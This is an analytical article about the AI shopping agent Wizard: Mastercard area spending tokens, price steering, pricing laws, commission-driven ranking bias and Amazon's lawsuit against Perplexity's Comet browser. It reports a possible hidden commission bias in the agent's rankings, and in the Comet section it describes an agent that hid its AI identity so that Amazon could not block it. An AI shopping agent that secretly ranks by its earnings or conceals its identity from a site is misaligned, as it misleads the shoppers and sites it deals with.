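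Mastercard's *Audiences* describes a separate product for marketers and shows how detailed the data for such small areas can be. The product ranks each ZIP+4 area from 1 to 20 by spending and predicts how likely people there are to spend over the next one to three months. Its categories include "Affluent Shoppers" and high spenders at luxury retailers. In a sample table, three neighbouring areas have scores of 95%, 46% and 84% for the same category. Mastercard leaves out scores when it can't combine or anonymise the data well enough. Insight Tokens may contain less information than this product.

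The data probably can't show which headphones people bought. A card network normally receives the shop's name, the amount and the date, but not the items. Marketers who order a custom audience from Mastercard can choose by amount, frequency, time, place and type of shop, but not by product. So the tokens can show that an area spends heavily at electronics shops, but PYMNTS probably goes too far in saying they reveal "what people actually buy".

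Mastercard has sometimes implied that the tokens would involve personal data. When Mastercard (2025) introduced them, it called their contents "permissioned insights" and said consumers would get more personalised experiences "with their consent". Ulrich (2026) also uses "permissioned" in *Ushering in the intelligence layer*. Asking for a shopper's consent would make little sense if the tokens held only neighbourhood averages. Most likely, Mastercard plans several kinds of token and Wizard is testing the kind based on areas, since the developer page lists the area data as one part of a larger suite. If so, Wizard's assurances about the pilot may not apply to later versions.

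### How neighbours' spending could change the ranking

Wizard hasn't disclosed how much weight it gives the tokens, but the earlier invented example of three pairs of headphones shows how they could affect scores. Suppose 90% of the weight goes to each pair's previous total and 10% to how well its price matches spending in the area. In a high-spending area, the $279 pair scores 10 for price match, the $199 pair 7 and the $129 pair 4. In a low-spending area, the $279 pair scores 4 and the $129 pair 10.

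| Pair | Without area data | High-spending area | Low-spending area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: over-ear, $279 | 7.30 | **7.57** | 6.97 |
| B: earbuds, $129 | 7.50 | 7.15 | **7.75** |
| C: foldable, $199 | **7.60** | 7.54 | 7.54 |

The most expensive pair rises from last place to first in the high-spending area, while the cheapest pair ranks first in the low-spending area, even though the request, the headphones and their prices are the same in both. With five places, Wizard would still show all three pairs, but if it had more than five products to choose from, one that would otherwise have come fifth could be left out. If Wizard recommended only one product, as Bridgeford hopes it eventually will, the pair the shopper saw would depend on the area.

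The effect could be larger if a language model makes the final selection. A note that people in the shopper's area spend little could act like the tight budgets in Cherep and colleagues' tests and lead the model to choose mainly on price, even if the shopper never mentioned money.

Bridgeford told PYMNTS that the tokens should turn more searches into purchases. More purchases would help Wizard but wouldn't prove that shoppers were choosing better products. Wizard and Mastercard said they would evaluate the pilot, but they had apparently published no results by early December.

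### The $50 and $400 coffee machines

Public accounts conflict over whose spending the tokens describe. In its May article, PYMNTS imagined two people searching for a coffee machine. One sees a $50 drip brewer because that is the price range "their spending history suggests", and the other sees a $400 espresso machine. Most readers would take "their spending history" to mean each person's own purchases, but Wizard's August statement rules that out.

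The phrase is PYMNTS's paraphrase, though, and the same article says the tokens contain "not individual transaction data, but patterns". PYMNTS probably worded the example loosely, and the history is that of the neighbourhood.

Area data could produce those results only if the two shoppers lived in different areas. A surgeon and a student in the same apartment building would normally get the same token, so both might see the $400 machine first. Someone who had just lost a job would also keep getting results that suited the neighbours.

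Even a fairly strong local pattern would often be wrong about individuals. If 60% of coffee machine buyers in an area spend over $300, putting expensive machines first would suit them but annoy the other 40%. Wizard could ask how much the shopper wants to spend, which takes a few seconds and works better than any average. In the headphones request, the shopper has already set a $300 limit.

The tokens may contain no personal data, but to use them Wizard has to know the shopper's location, which is personal data. An IP address usually gives only a rough location. Using data for a single street would require something more precise, such as a delivery address or the phone's location. Wizard hasn't explained which it uses.

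The tokens could also have a lasting effect even if Wizard deletes them after each session. If a shopper clicks on the $400 machine because it appeared first, Wizard can record the click, and its software might later treat it as evidence that the shopper likes expensive coffee machines.

### Different products or different prices

Showing people different coffee machines is called price steering when it leads some of them to more expensive ones. Charging people different prices for the same machine is personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing when it relies on personal data. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, defines it as offering the same product to two people at two different prices.

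The *Wall Street Journal* reported an example of each in 2012. The office supplies chain Staples showed one online customer a price of $15.79 for a stapler and showed another, a few miles away, a price of $14.29 for the same one. Its online prices seemed to depend partly on how close people lived to competing shops, and the areas with lower prices tended to have higher incomes. The travel site Orbitz had found that Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels, so it began showing them some more expensive hotels, though it didn't charge them more for the same room.

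Insight Tokens would let Wizard do what Orbitz did, but Wizard can't easily copy Staples, because retailers set the prices even when people pay inside Wizard. Discounts could change that, since Ulrich lists offers and rewards among the tokens' uses, and if only some areas get a discount, shoppers elsewhere pay more for the same product. Wizard hasn't announced any such offers.

There is a reasonable case for adjusting which products people see, because Wizard shows only five and can't cover every price range well. A shopper who would never spend more than $60 on a coffee machine has no use for five espresso machines at $400. People also sometimes leave out their budget because they don't know what a decent machine costs, and local spending may then be a better guide than a guess.

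But the shopper doesn't know why a product came first. Someone on an expensive street might buy the $279 headphones when the $199 pair would have suited them just as well. Steering can harm people in poorer areas too, because they may never see a better product that they would have saved up for. And because many American neighbourhoods differ by race as well as income, area data could lead Wizard to show Black and white shoppers different products without anyone intending it.

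Other websites have steered shoppers. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak and colleagues tested 16 retail and travel sites and found some kind of personalisation on nine, including Expedia and Hotels.com, which steered some users towards more expensive hotels. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gave the hypothetical example of a shop putting more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results for new parents. Neither the study nor the FTC's example shows how much extra people paid.

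To check whether Wizard steers people, an outsider could send it the same requests from a rich area and a poor one and compare the average prices of the five products it returns. They would need to repeat each request from the same place, because results can also vary by chance. Wizard could answer much of the criticism by telling shoppers when local spending had affected their results and letting them turn that influence off.

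### What the law covers

The new state and city laws are mostly about prices, so they probably don't cover steering. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's ban in July. According to The News International's *New Jersey approves landmark consumer protection law against 'surveillance pricing'* (2026), it stops retailers from using personal data to charge different prices for identical products, so it probably doesn't prevent steering one shopper to a $50 brewer and another to a $400 espresso machine. The law may not apply to Wizard's products, since MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes it as a grocery law and Wizard doesn't offer groceries.

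New York City's measure, which the City Council approved in November, sounds broader. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* describes a ban on using personal data to offer customers different prices for "the same goods and services". That wording could cover headphones, but it would still allow Wizard to show different products to different shoppers.

New York State requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In June, its legislature sent the governor a bill that would ban the practice for certain goods and services, Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reports. In August, California's legislature was still considering a bill to restrict individualised prices, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*.

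These laws concern personal data, so they could also fail to cover a shop that sets prices using area averages. The shop could argue that an average for 20 households isn't personal data. But it needs the customer's address to know which average to use, and an address usually is personal data. Whether each law applies would depend on how it defines the term.

No federal law appears to ban either practice outright. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts some price discrimination, but it protects competing businesses that buy goods, not individual shoppers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, which in some cases includes steering. Wizard's conduct could be deceptive if it said that it ranked products only on quality while moving expensive ones up for people in rich areas, or if it stored token data after promising never to do so.

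States have similar consumer protection laws. Law360's *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk*, by lawyers at Steptoe, describes increased state enforcement and advises businesses to look closely at how they use customer data in pricing.

### The planned personal profiles

When Wizard announced the Mastercard partnership in April, Bridgeford said a shopping agent "should know you well enough to make recommendations you actually trust", according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Stripe Help Wizard Personalize Agentic Shopping*. An area average is too general for that, but the personal "Wizards" she described to Lazarus might work, since they would use each shopper's own budget and favourite brands. They could also tell the surgeon from the student. Someone who had bought a $25 kettle and a $30 toaster through Wizard would probably prefer the $50 coffee machine, wherever they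 lived.

Wizard's August promise not to build profiles covers only the data in the tokens. Shoppers have to consult the company's privacy notice about any other data. The March 2024 notice predates the shopping agent, so Wizard may have since replaced it.

That notice lets Wizard collect a shopper's name, address, purchases, searches, clicks and precise location. It lists two services, Hotjar and FullStory, that can record a visit to the site and replay it. It also allows profiling. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly important effects, but choosing which coffee machines to show is very unlikely to count as one.

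Wizard promises ad-free results, but the notice also lets advertising partners collect information on Wizard's site and use it to target people elsewhere. It names Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Someone could look at coffee machines on Wizard and then see ads for them on Instagram.

In a section for Californians, Wizard states that it "sells" or "shares" personal information to advertise its own products. California's definition of a sale includes exchanges for benefits other than money, so Wizard may not be paid for the data. The categories it lists as sold or shared include purchases, location and the inferences that make up a consumer's profile. A shopper's budget and favourite brands would fit easily into the last category.

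The same list includes information about health and sexual orientation. Wizard could easily learn about a shopper's health, for instance from a request for a moisturiser that suits eczema. Another part of the notice limits the use of sensitive information to purposes such as providing the service and preventing fraud, which seems to contradict the list. Some of the text may come from a template that nobody checked carefully, since the entry for YouTube directs readers to TikTok's privacy policy. The list may therefore overstate what Wizard shares, but shoppers can't tell from the notice whether it does.

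Californians can opt out of the sale and sharing of their data by contacting Wizard or using a browser setting called Global Privacy Control. In states that require websites to respect that setting, Wizard says it turns off every cookie the site doesn't need. Elsewhere, it may turn off only advertising and social media cookies. Shoppers may also be able to see, correct or delete their data, depending on the law where they live.

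The notice sets no fixed limit on how long Wizard keeps personal information, and it allows the company to transfer the data in a sale or bankruptcy. Such a transfer is a realistic possibility because Wizard has announced no funding since 2021. A large retailer that bought the company could get a record of what people had considered buying from its competitors.

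## How Wizard earns money and whether it is independent

Wizard is free for shoppers, so its income has to come from shops. At launch, Wizard told Lazarus that its initial business model combined take rates and affiliate revenue, and declined to say more. A take rate is the share of a sale that an intermediary keeps, so it presumably applies to native checkout. Affiliate revenue is the commission retailers pay for sales that began with a link on another site. Most of Wizard's results are links, so most of its income is probably affiliate commission.

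Wizard hasn't published its rates, named the shops that pay it or reported how much it has earned. Bridgeford told AdExchanger that the business model was "probably not something we want to comment on right now". Wizard's launch announcement promised "direct sales to merchant partners" but didn't mention that Wizard would take a share. A startup has an ordinary reason to keep its rates secret, since each retailer would bargain harder if it knew what the last one had agreed to pay. But knowing the rates would also help shoppers judge whether to trust the five products they see.

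### Three meanings of "independent"

Wizard presents itself as an "independent, ad-free alternative" to shopping on marketplaces. "Independent" could simply mean that no retailer or AI laboratory owns the company. AdExchanger uses the word this way when it contrasts Wizard with agents attached to one language model or retailer. Wizard seems to be independent in this sense, since none of its known investors is a retailer or an AI laboratory, and Lore has left Walmart. Its lead investor, NEA, also led an early funding round for Perplexity, an AI search company with its own shopping features, but venture firms often back companies whose products overlap.

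"Independent" could also mean that nobody can buy a place in the results. Bridgeford told AdExchanger that none of the five products is a sponsored listing and that brands and retailers can't pay to influence the results. AdExchanger also reports that Wizard plans never to accept ads. She contrasts this with marketplace agents, saying that 54% of what they show is advertising. Nobody outside the company has checked Wizard's results for paid placements, but no public evidence contradicts her.

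A stricter meaning of independence is that Wizard ranks products without regard to how much each sale would earn it. Wizard doesn't seem to have promised this explicitly. Its summary of the AdExchanger article calls the recommendations "unbiased", and Bridgeford told PYMNTS that the winning agent would serve shoppers "in a non-biased way", but neither statement mentions commission. No public list of Wizard's ranking signals includes commission, but the lists are short and differ slightly, so the omission is only weak evidence that commission doesn't affect the ranking.

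Taken literally, Bridgeford's promise that retailers can't pay for influence covers commission, because a shop that moved up the ranking by raising the commission it pays would have paid for influence. But most people would take the promise to be about advertising, and a company could ban all ads and still let commission affect its ranking.

Wizard could easily make a clearer promise. Shopadar, a small price comparison site, states that it doesn't reorder results "based on commission rate, affiliate relationship, or any payment from retailers". It ranks by price, lowest first, so a visitor can check the order. Wizard's ranking is secret, so shoppers couldn't check a similar promise, but a regulator could hold the company to it.

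### How commission could bias the ranking

An invented example with two vacuum cleaners shows how this could happen without any advertising.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $280 | $250 |
| Commission rate | 3% | 8% |
| Commission per sale | $8.40 | $20.00 |
| Share of viewers who buy | 10% | 6% |
| Average earned per showing | $0.84 | **$1.20** |

If Wizard showed each product to 1,000 people, 100 would buy A and 60 would buy B. Wizard would earn $840 from A and $1,200 from B, so software that ranked by expected revenue would put B first, even though more shoppers want A. The results would contain no sponsored listing, and because B is cheaper than A, testing whether the software steers shoppers towards expensive products would not reveal the bias.

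No public evidence shows that Wizard ranks products this way. The Mastercard pilot does already give it one part of the calculation, an estimate of how likely people are to buy. Ranking by that estimate alone would put product A first. Product B comes first only when the software multiplies the estimate by the price and the commission rate.

Even a small weight on commission could change a ranking. In the earlier headphones example, the winner led by 0.1 points out of ten, so a slightly larger bonus for the shop that paid the highest commission could have changed the winner.

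Wizard's ranking could also become biased without anyone at the company intending it. When a shopper follows a link and buys something, Wizard probably learns of the sale mainly through the retailer's affiliate programme, which records it to pay the commission. Products from shops without such a programme would appear not to sell, so a ranking model trained on recorded purchases would favour shops that pay commission. Much the same would happen if engineers compared two versions of the ranking and kept whichever earned more.

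Charging every shop the same percentage would reduce the problem, but expensive products would still have an advantage. At a 5% commission, a $300 vacuum cleaner that 5% of viewers buy would earn Wizard an average of $0.75 each time it is shown, while a $150 model that 8% buy would earn $0.60. With a flat fee per sale, the product that viewers bought most often would also earn Wizard the most.

The bias does less harm when it affects only the choice of shop. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones for $249, and one pays Wizard a 1% commission while the other pays 5%. Wizard would earn $2.49 from the first and $12.45 from the second. The shopper pays the same either way, though the first shop may deliver faster or have a better returns policy.

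### When steering pays

Economists have studied this conflict in other markets. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien model a company that helps consumers find shops and earns money from those shops. They show that the company can profit by making consumers search more than they would like, because it earns more from each visit even though it attracts fewer visitors.

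In the vacuum cleaner example, putting B first raises income per showing by 43%, so Wizard would earn more overall as long as it kept at least 70% of the searches it would otherwise have had. It might lose more than 30% of those searches if users felt misled, because they can switch to ChatGPT in seconds. But someone who buys B and finds it good enough may never learn that A would have suited them better.

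*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), by Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, concerns advisers who recommend products such as investments or medical treatments. The adviser in the model cares about both the commission and whether the product suits the customer. If two competing sellers are alike, they offer equal commissions, and the two influences cancel out. If one has lower costs, it can afford to pay a higher commission, which shifts the advice towards it. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can backfire, partly because these policies can move customers away from the lower-cost seller.

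That argument gives Wizard's shoppers limited reassurance. A shop may pay an 8% commission because it is efficient, or because it charges high prices and has a wide profit margin to share. The model also suggests that, when looking for bias, differences between commission rates matter more than the average rate.

### Services that let payments affect what people saw

Wizard's affiliate income is much like the routine fees that booking sites paid Trivago, a hotel comparison site, for each click that sent them a customer. Trivago advertised that it helped people find cheap hotel rooms. In 2020, Australia's Federal Court found that it had misled consumers because its algorithm gave significant weight to the size of the fee. A more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. In 2022, the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

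In a more blatant case, the FTC alleged in 2020 that the student loan comparison site LendEDU had called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to lenders. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000.

AdExchanger describes the browser extension Honey as a forerunner of AI shopping agents. Honey was free, earned affiliate commission and claimed to find shoppers the best discount codes. In December 2024, the YouTuber MegaLag accused it of replacing other people's affiliate links with its own and letting partner shops control which codes shoppers saw. Honey's owner, PayPal, replied that it followed industry rules.

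These cases show that a service can hide this kind of influence for years. But many other services earn commission without facing such accusations, so readers can't infer from these cases how likely Wizard is to do the same.

### What US rules require

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, include an example that closely resembles Wizard's headphones search. In it, a website ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher positions. The FTC considers this deceptive even if the site never claims to be objective. Disclosing that manufacturers pay the site wouldn't be enough, because the payments determine the order.

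The FTC says a site that only earns affiliate commission and doesn't sell higher rankings should disclose the commission clearly and conspicuously. For Wizard, this would mean a short notice near the five products, where shoppers would see it before clicking. But shoppers who read only "we may earn a commission" wouldn't know if commission had changed the order.

The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law and aren't binding by themselves. They mostly describe human endorsers and review sites, so Wizard could argue that its software's recommendations are different, though that argument looks weak for a company that promises "trusted recommendations".

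Wizard could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the range of its commission rates and stating that commission plays no part in choosing or ranking products or in training its software. An auditor could then test that statement by taking 10,000 past searches, shuffling the commission rates among the candidate products and running the ranking again. If the results changed, the software would be using the rates.

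That test would miss a model that had already learned to rank products higher when the shop pays a commission. To catch this, the auditor would also need to check whether products with higher commissions ranked above others that human graders had scored equally. Wizard already employs graders, so it has some of the data.

Outsiders could run a cruder test by repeating the same searches every day and checking whether a shop's products move in the results after it announces a new commission rate. Skimlinks' *Terms of Service*, which govern a large affiliate network, allow shops to change their rates with immediate effect. A single move would prove little, since prices and stock also change, but a pattern across 20 shops would be hard to dismiss.

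### The advantage Best Buy gets

A partner can gain an advantage without paying for placement. Modern Retail's *Inside Marc Lore and Melissa Bridgeford’s AI shopping agent Wizard* (2026) reports that Best Buy's direct data connection improves Wizard's catalogue, so Best Buy can appear among the top five options when Wizard recommends a product the retailer carries. Wizard says that brands and retailers cannot pay to influence its recommendations.

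Retailers with a direct connection to Wizard can gain an advantage even if its ranking doesn't favour them. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally good headphone listings, half come from Best Buy and half from shops without a direct connection. If Wizard drops 2% of Best Buy's listings and 20% of the others because of missing or doubtful data, 49 and 40 remain, giving Best Buy 55% of the candidates. Native checkout could increase Best Buy's share further if it leads to more purchases and the software learns from them.

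Much of this helps shoppers, because it gives them correct prices and current stock information. But Best Buy probably also pays Wizard a take rate, so if Best Buy's products ranked unusually high, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the cause was better data or the payment.

OpenAI's checkout feature in ChatGPT raised a similar question. At launch, OpenAI said that products with the feature got no preference in the results. But when several shops sold the same product, their order depended partly on whether they supported the feature. OpenAI said it did this to improve the user's experience, which is plausible, but it also earned a fee when people used the feature.

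Wizard could keep payment from affecting data quality by accepting direct feeds free of charge from any shop, including those that pay no commission. It doesn't appear to have announced such an offer. A small headphone maker would still need staff to build and maintain the feed, so large retailers would keep some of their advantage.

### Seven orders to recover $30

Commission on electronics is usually low. In April 2020, Amazon cut its affiliate rate from 6% to 3% for headphones and from 5% to 1% for groceries. Wizard doesn't list Amazon's products, but Amazon's rates are a useful guide to what a large retailer will pay for a referral.

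Fees for completing a sale can be higher. Retail Brew (2026) reported in January that businesses using the e-commerce platform Shopify would pay OpenAI 4% on purchases made through ChatGPT's checkout, on top of Shopify's own charges. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* compares this with the 15% Amazon typically charges outside sellers.

Suppose Wizard spends $30 on advertising and promotion to win each customer, and the customer's average order is $150. The $30 is an assumption, since Wizard hasn't published its real cost.

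| Rate | Where a company has charged or paid it | Wizard's income from a $150 order | Orders needed to recover $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Amazon affiliate rate for groceries, 2020 | $1.50 | 20 |
| 3% | Amazon affiliate rate for headphones, 2020 | $4.50 | **7** |
| 4% | ChatGPT checkout, early 2026 | $6.00 | 5 |
| 15% | Typical Amazon marketplace fee | $22.50 | 2 |

At 3%, Wizard needs seven orders to recover the cost of winning a customer, not counting staff and computing. A customer who placed four orders a year would take nearly two years to reach seven, and most people don't buy four $150 electronic products a year. Wizard therefore needs customers to come back for other things, such as skin care or kitchen goods.

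The real figure may be worse, because shops don't usually pay commission on the whole amount the customer spends. Amazon's *Associates Program Policies* exclude shipping, taxes, credits and several other charges. If the $150 includes $6 for shipping and 8% sales tax on the goods, the goods cost $133.33 and a 3% commission is $4.00. If an affiliate network keeps a quarter of that, Wizard gets $3.00 and needs ten orders. Returns would reduce its income further.

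At $4.50 an order, Wizard would need about 2.2 million orders a year to cover its payroll, estimated earlier at about $10 million. Those orders would bring retailers about $333 million in sales. Wizard would have to win those customers cheaply. AdExchanger notes that launching as a website spared it the expense of building an app's audience from zero, but Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI shopping, told Modern Retail that startups like Wizard will have to spend heavily to find customers.

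Higher commissions would help Wizard financially. *Agentic Commerce Meets Retail ROI*, an opinion article in the trade publication Retail TouchPoints, urges retailers to move more of their budgets into affiliate commissions for AI agents and to return part of the money to shoppers as cashback or loyalty points. But if only some retailers did this, the gap between commission rates would grow, and so would Wizard's incentive to favour the retailers that pay more.

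Wizard might also negotiate a higher rate for native checkout, since it would handle more of the sale. Whether this raises its income depends on how many people use the feature. According to Axios, a Walmart executive said that shoppers bought a third as often inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to Walmart's website. If the same were true of Wizard, it would need a 9% rate on native checkout to earn as much per shopper as it would from a link that pays 3%. However, ChatGPT's checkout was new and worked differently, so Wizard's results could be much better.

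### How rivals pay for their shopping features

OpenAI tried charging merchants a fee on each sale, then largely abandoned the idea. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to take a small fee on each purchase when its checkout feature launched. The 4% fee for Shopify merchants began on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026).

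Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* cites Shopify's president as saying that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, and a report that people researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there. This is a bad sign for Wizard's universal cart. It's less of a problem for affiliate links, which can earn money when people research in one place and buy in another.

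Advertising has done far better for OpenAI. The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, two days before Wizard launched. According to OpenAI's help pages, ads can appear on the free plan and a plan called Go, but not on the Plus, Pro or business plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The number of advertisers has since risen from 20,000 to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

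EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by early December. That figure followed the Cyber Monday sales and may not last, but the rate had already been $2 billion before the holidays. At the $3 billion rate, OpenAI earns roughly $3 a year in advertising for each of its more than a billion weekly users. Wizard could earn more than that from a single $150 order, but it has no comparable audience.

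OpenAI labels its ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and says they don't influence those answers. If they don't, ChatGPT's recommendations could be as free of paid influence as Wizard's, even with an ad on the same screen. A separate, labelled ad is also easier for a shopper to disregard than a commission that affects the order of the results.

Perplexity, by contrast, began phasing out ads in 2025. It had been one of the first AI companies to run them, labelling them and placing them below its answers. An executive told the *Financial Times* that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*. The company now relies on subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine*.

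Trust may not have been Perplexity's only reason for renouncing ads, since they weren't selling and it had little to lose. EMARKETER reports that the advertising effort had lost momentum, that its head left within nine months and that Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while it was struggling to make money from AI search.

Surveys suggest that people dislike ads in AI tools. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. Bridgeford gave PYMNTS a figure of 75% for ads in AI agents. But OpenAI says its own measures of trust have stayed strong as it has expanded advertising, and advertisers keep joining. People may say in polls that ads bother them but still use the free service.

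Other companies can keep their assistants free of ads because they earn money elsewhere. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic has committed to keeping its Claude chatbot ad-free and relies on business contracts and subscriptions. In February, Google was showing ads in its AI search features but not yet in Gemini. Wizard has neither subscriptions nor another large business to fall back on, so low commissions would make it harder to keep its promise never to accept ads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024, but ChatGPT had ads less than two years later.

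## Which shops Wizard can reach

Wizard can recommend and earn commission on products only from shops it covers, and it doesn't appear to have published a list of them. An outside agent can get a shop's products in four ways, some of which need much more cooperation from the shop than others.

### Four routes to a shop's products

A direct data feed is the most reliable method. The shop sends the agent its catalogue, prices and stock, or lets the agent's software look them up, as Best Buy does for Wizard. This requires an agreement and some engineering on both sides. The shop can leave products out, restrict how the agent uses the data or end the arrangement. One agreement sometimes covers many shops. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* describes how Muse, the personal AI agent Meta launched in September 2026, searches the combined catalogue of businesses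 that use Shopify. Users can pay through Shopify's checkout.

An affiliate feed is a file of products that a shop gives to the websites in its affiliate programme. A website has to apply to join, and the shop can turn it down. Wizard probably relies heavily on these feeds, because they come with the links that earn its commission. Shops prepare the feeds for advertising, so they may lack details such as whether headphones resist sweat. Some shops update them only once a day, so headphones that sell out at noon can stay in the feed until the next morning.

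Software can also read a shop's public pages, much as a search engine does. Fortune reported in November 2025 that many shopping chatbots simply take product listings and give the user a link. Reading pages this way requires no agreement with the shop, but the shop can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular bots to stay away. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* says these requests aren't legally binding. A shop can still block the bot's connections or sue. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting data from public pages probably didn't break the main federal hacking law, but a lower court later held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms. The prices the software collects also go out of date when pages change between visits, and a redesign can stop the software from working.

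The fourth way is to operate the site as a customer would. According to PPC Land, Muse can open a browser and fill out forms for its user. The user gives permission, and often a login, but retailers and AI companies disagree about whether the shop must also consent. Parvez (2026) explains in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that sites may block agents for security reasons, mistake them for scrapers (software that copies pages in bulk) or ban them deliberately. For TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked ChatGPT's agent to buy dental chews for a puppy, but it couldn't do anything on Amazon.

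### The missing Amazon listings

Wizard showed no Amazon listings at launch. Bridgeford told Modern Retail that the product was "continuing to evolve" and that Wizard would add more retailers over time. She didn't attribute the lack of Amazon listings to Amazon's restrictions on outside agents. By early December 2026, Wizard had apparently not announced any.

Her answer explains very little, since Amazon is the first shop most people would expect to find. Amazon has an affiliate programme, so Wizard could apply to link to its products. Perhaps Amazon's conditions don't suit an AI service, or perhaps Wizard would rather not send shoppers to the marketplace it wants to replace.

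Industry estimates from recent years put Amazon's share of US online sales at roughly 40%, so even if Wizard covered every other online shop, those shops would account for only about 60% of sales. Best Buy and others sell many of the same products as Amazon, so Wizard would miss only those sold nowhere else, such as some of Amazon's own brands and the goods of some small companies. Nobody seems to have published what share of Amazon's sales these products make up, so the table shows three possibilities.

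| Share of Amazon's sales that come from products sold only there | Share of all US online sales |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |

In the middle case, a tenth of online spending goes to products that Wizard could never recommend. That share is probably smaller for headphones, since the big brands sell through several shops, and larger for things like phone cases and kitchen gadgets.

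Wizard can also miss a product that other shops sell. Suppose a pair of headphones costs $319 at Best Buy and $289 on Amazon. Wizard would remove that pair for a shopper with a $300 limit because it has only Best Buy's price.

Wizard does not cover Amazon, so it can at most find the best product in the shops it does cover. Its launch promise of the best recommendations "from across the web" is therefore too strong. Bridgeford wants to spare shoppers from opening extra tabs, but anyone who wants the lowest price still has to check Amazon separately.

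A service can succeed despite a gap like this. Bridgeford told AdExchanger that the travel site Kayak is an example of a specialist that is superior in its field. Southwest Airlines kept its fares off Kayak until 2024, and people used Kayak anyway. But Southwest carries roughly a fifth of domestic passengers, so that gap was about half as large as Wizard's.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity tried to shop on Amazon without an agreement. SiliconANGLE (2025) writes that Amazon reportedly asked it to stop using AI agents there around late 2024, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, a web browser it released in 2025. Comet's AI assistant sends screenshots of the user's open page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text, but Comet's didn't reveal that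 an AI agent was active, which made it harder for Amazon to block.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon counted as losses the many hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

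Perplexity's basic defence, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, was that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so someone with an Amazon account may use software to shop there. Perplexity also argued that its computers had never connected to Amazon's, because the user's browser did that. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while Comet's assistant acts on its own under the direction of Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity is therefore responsible.

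In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, though she had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, required Perplexity to stay out of those accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

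On 4 August, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the customer accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's system by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Because the hacking law is mainly criminal, courts interpret any ambiguity in it against liability. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary Comet users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

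The judges weren't persuaded that Amazon would suffer serious harm either. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, repeats an earlier description of Chesney's ruling as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents, and concludes that the Ninth Circuit appears to have agreed.

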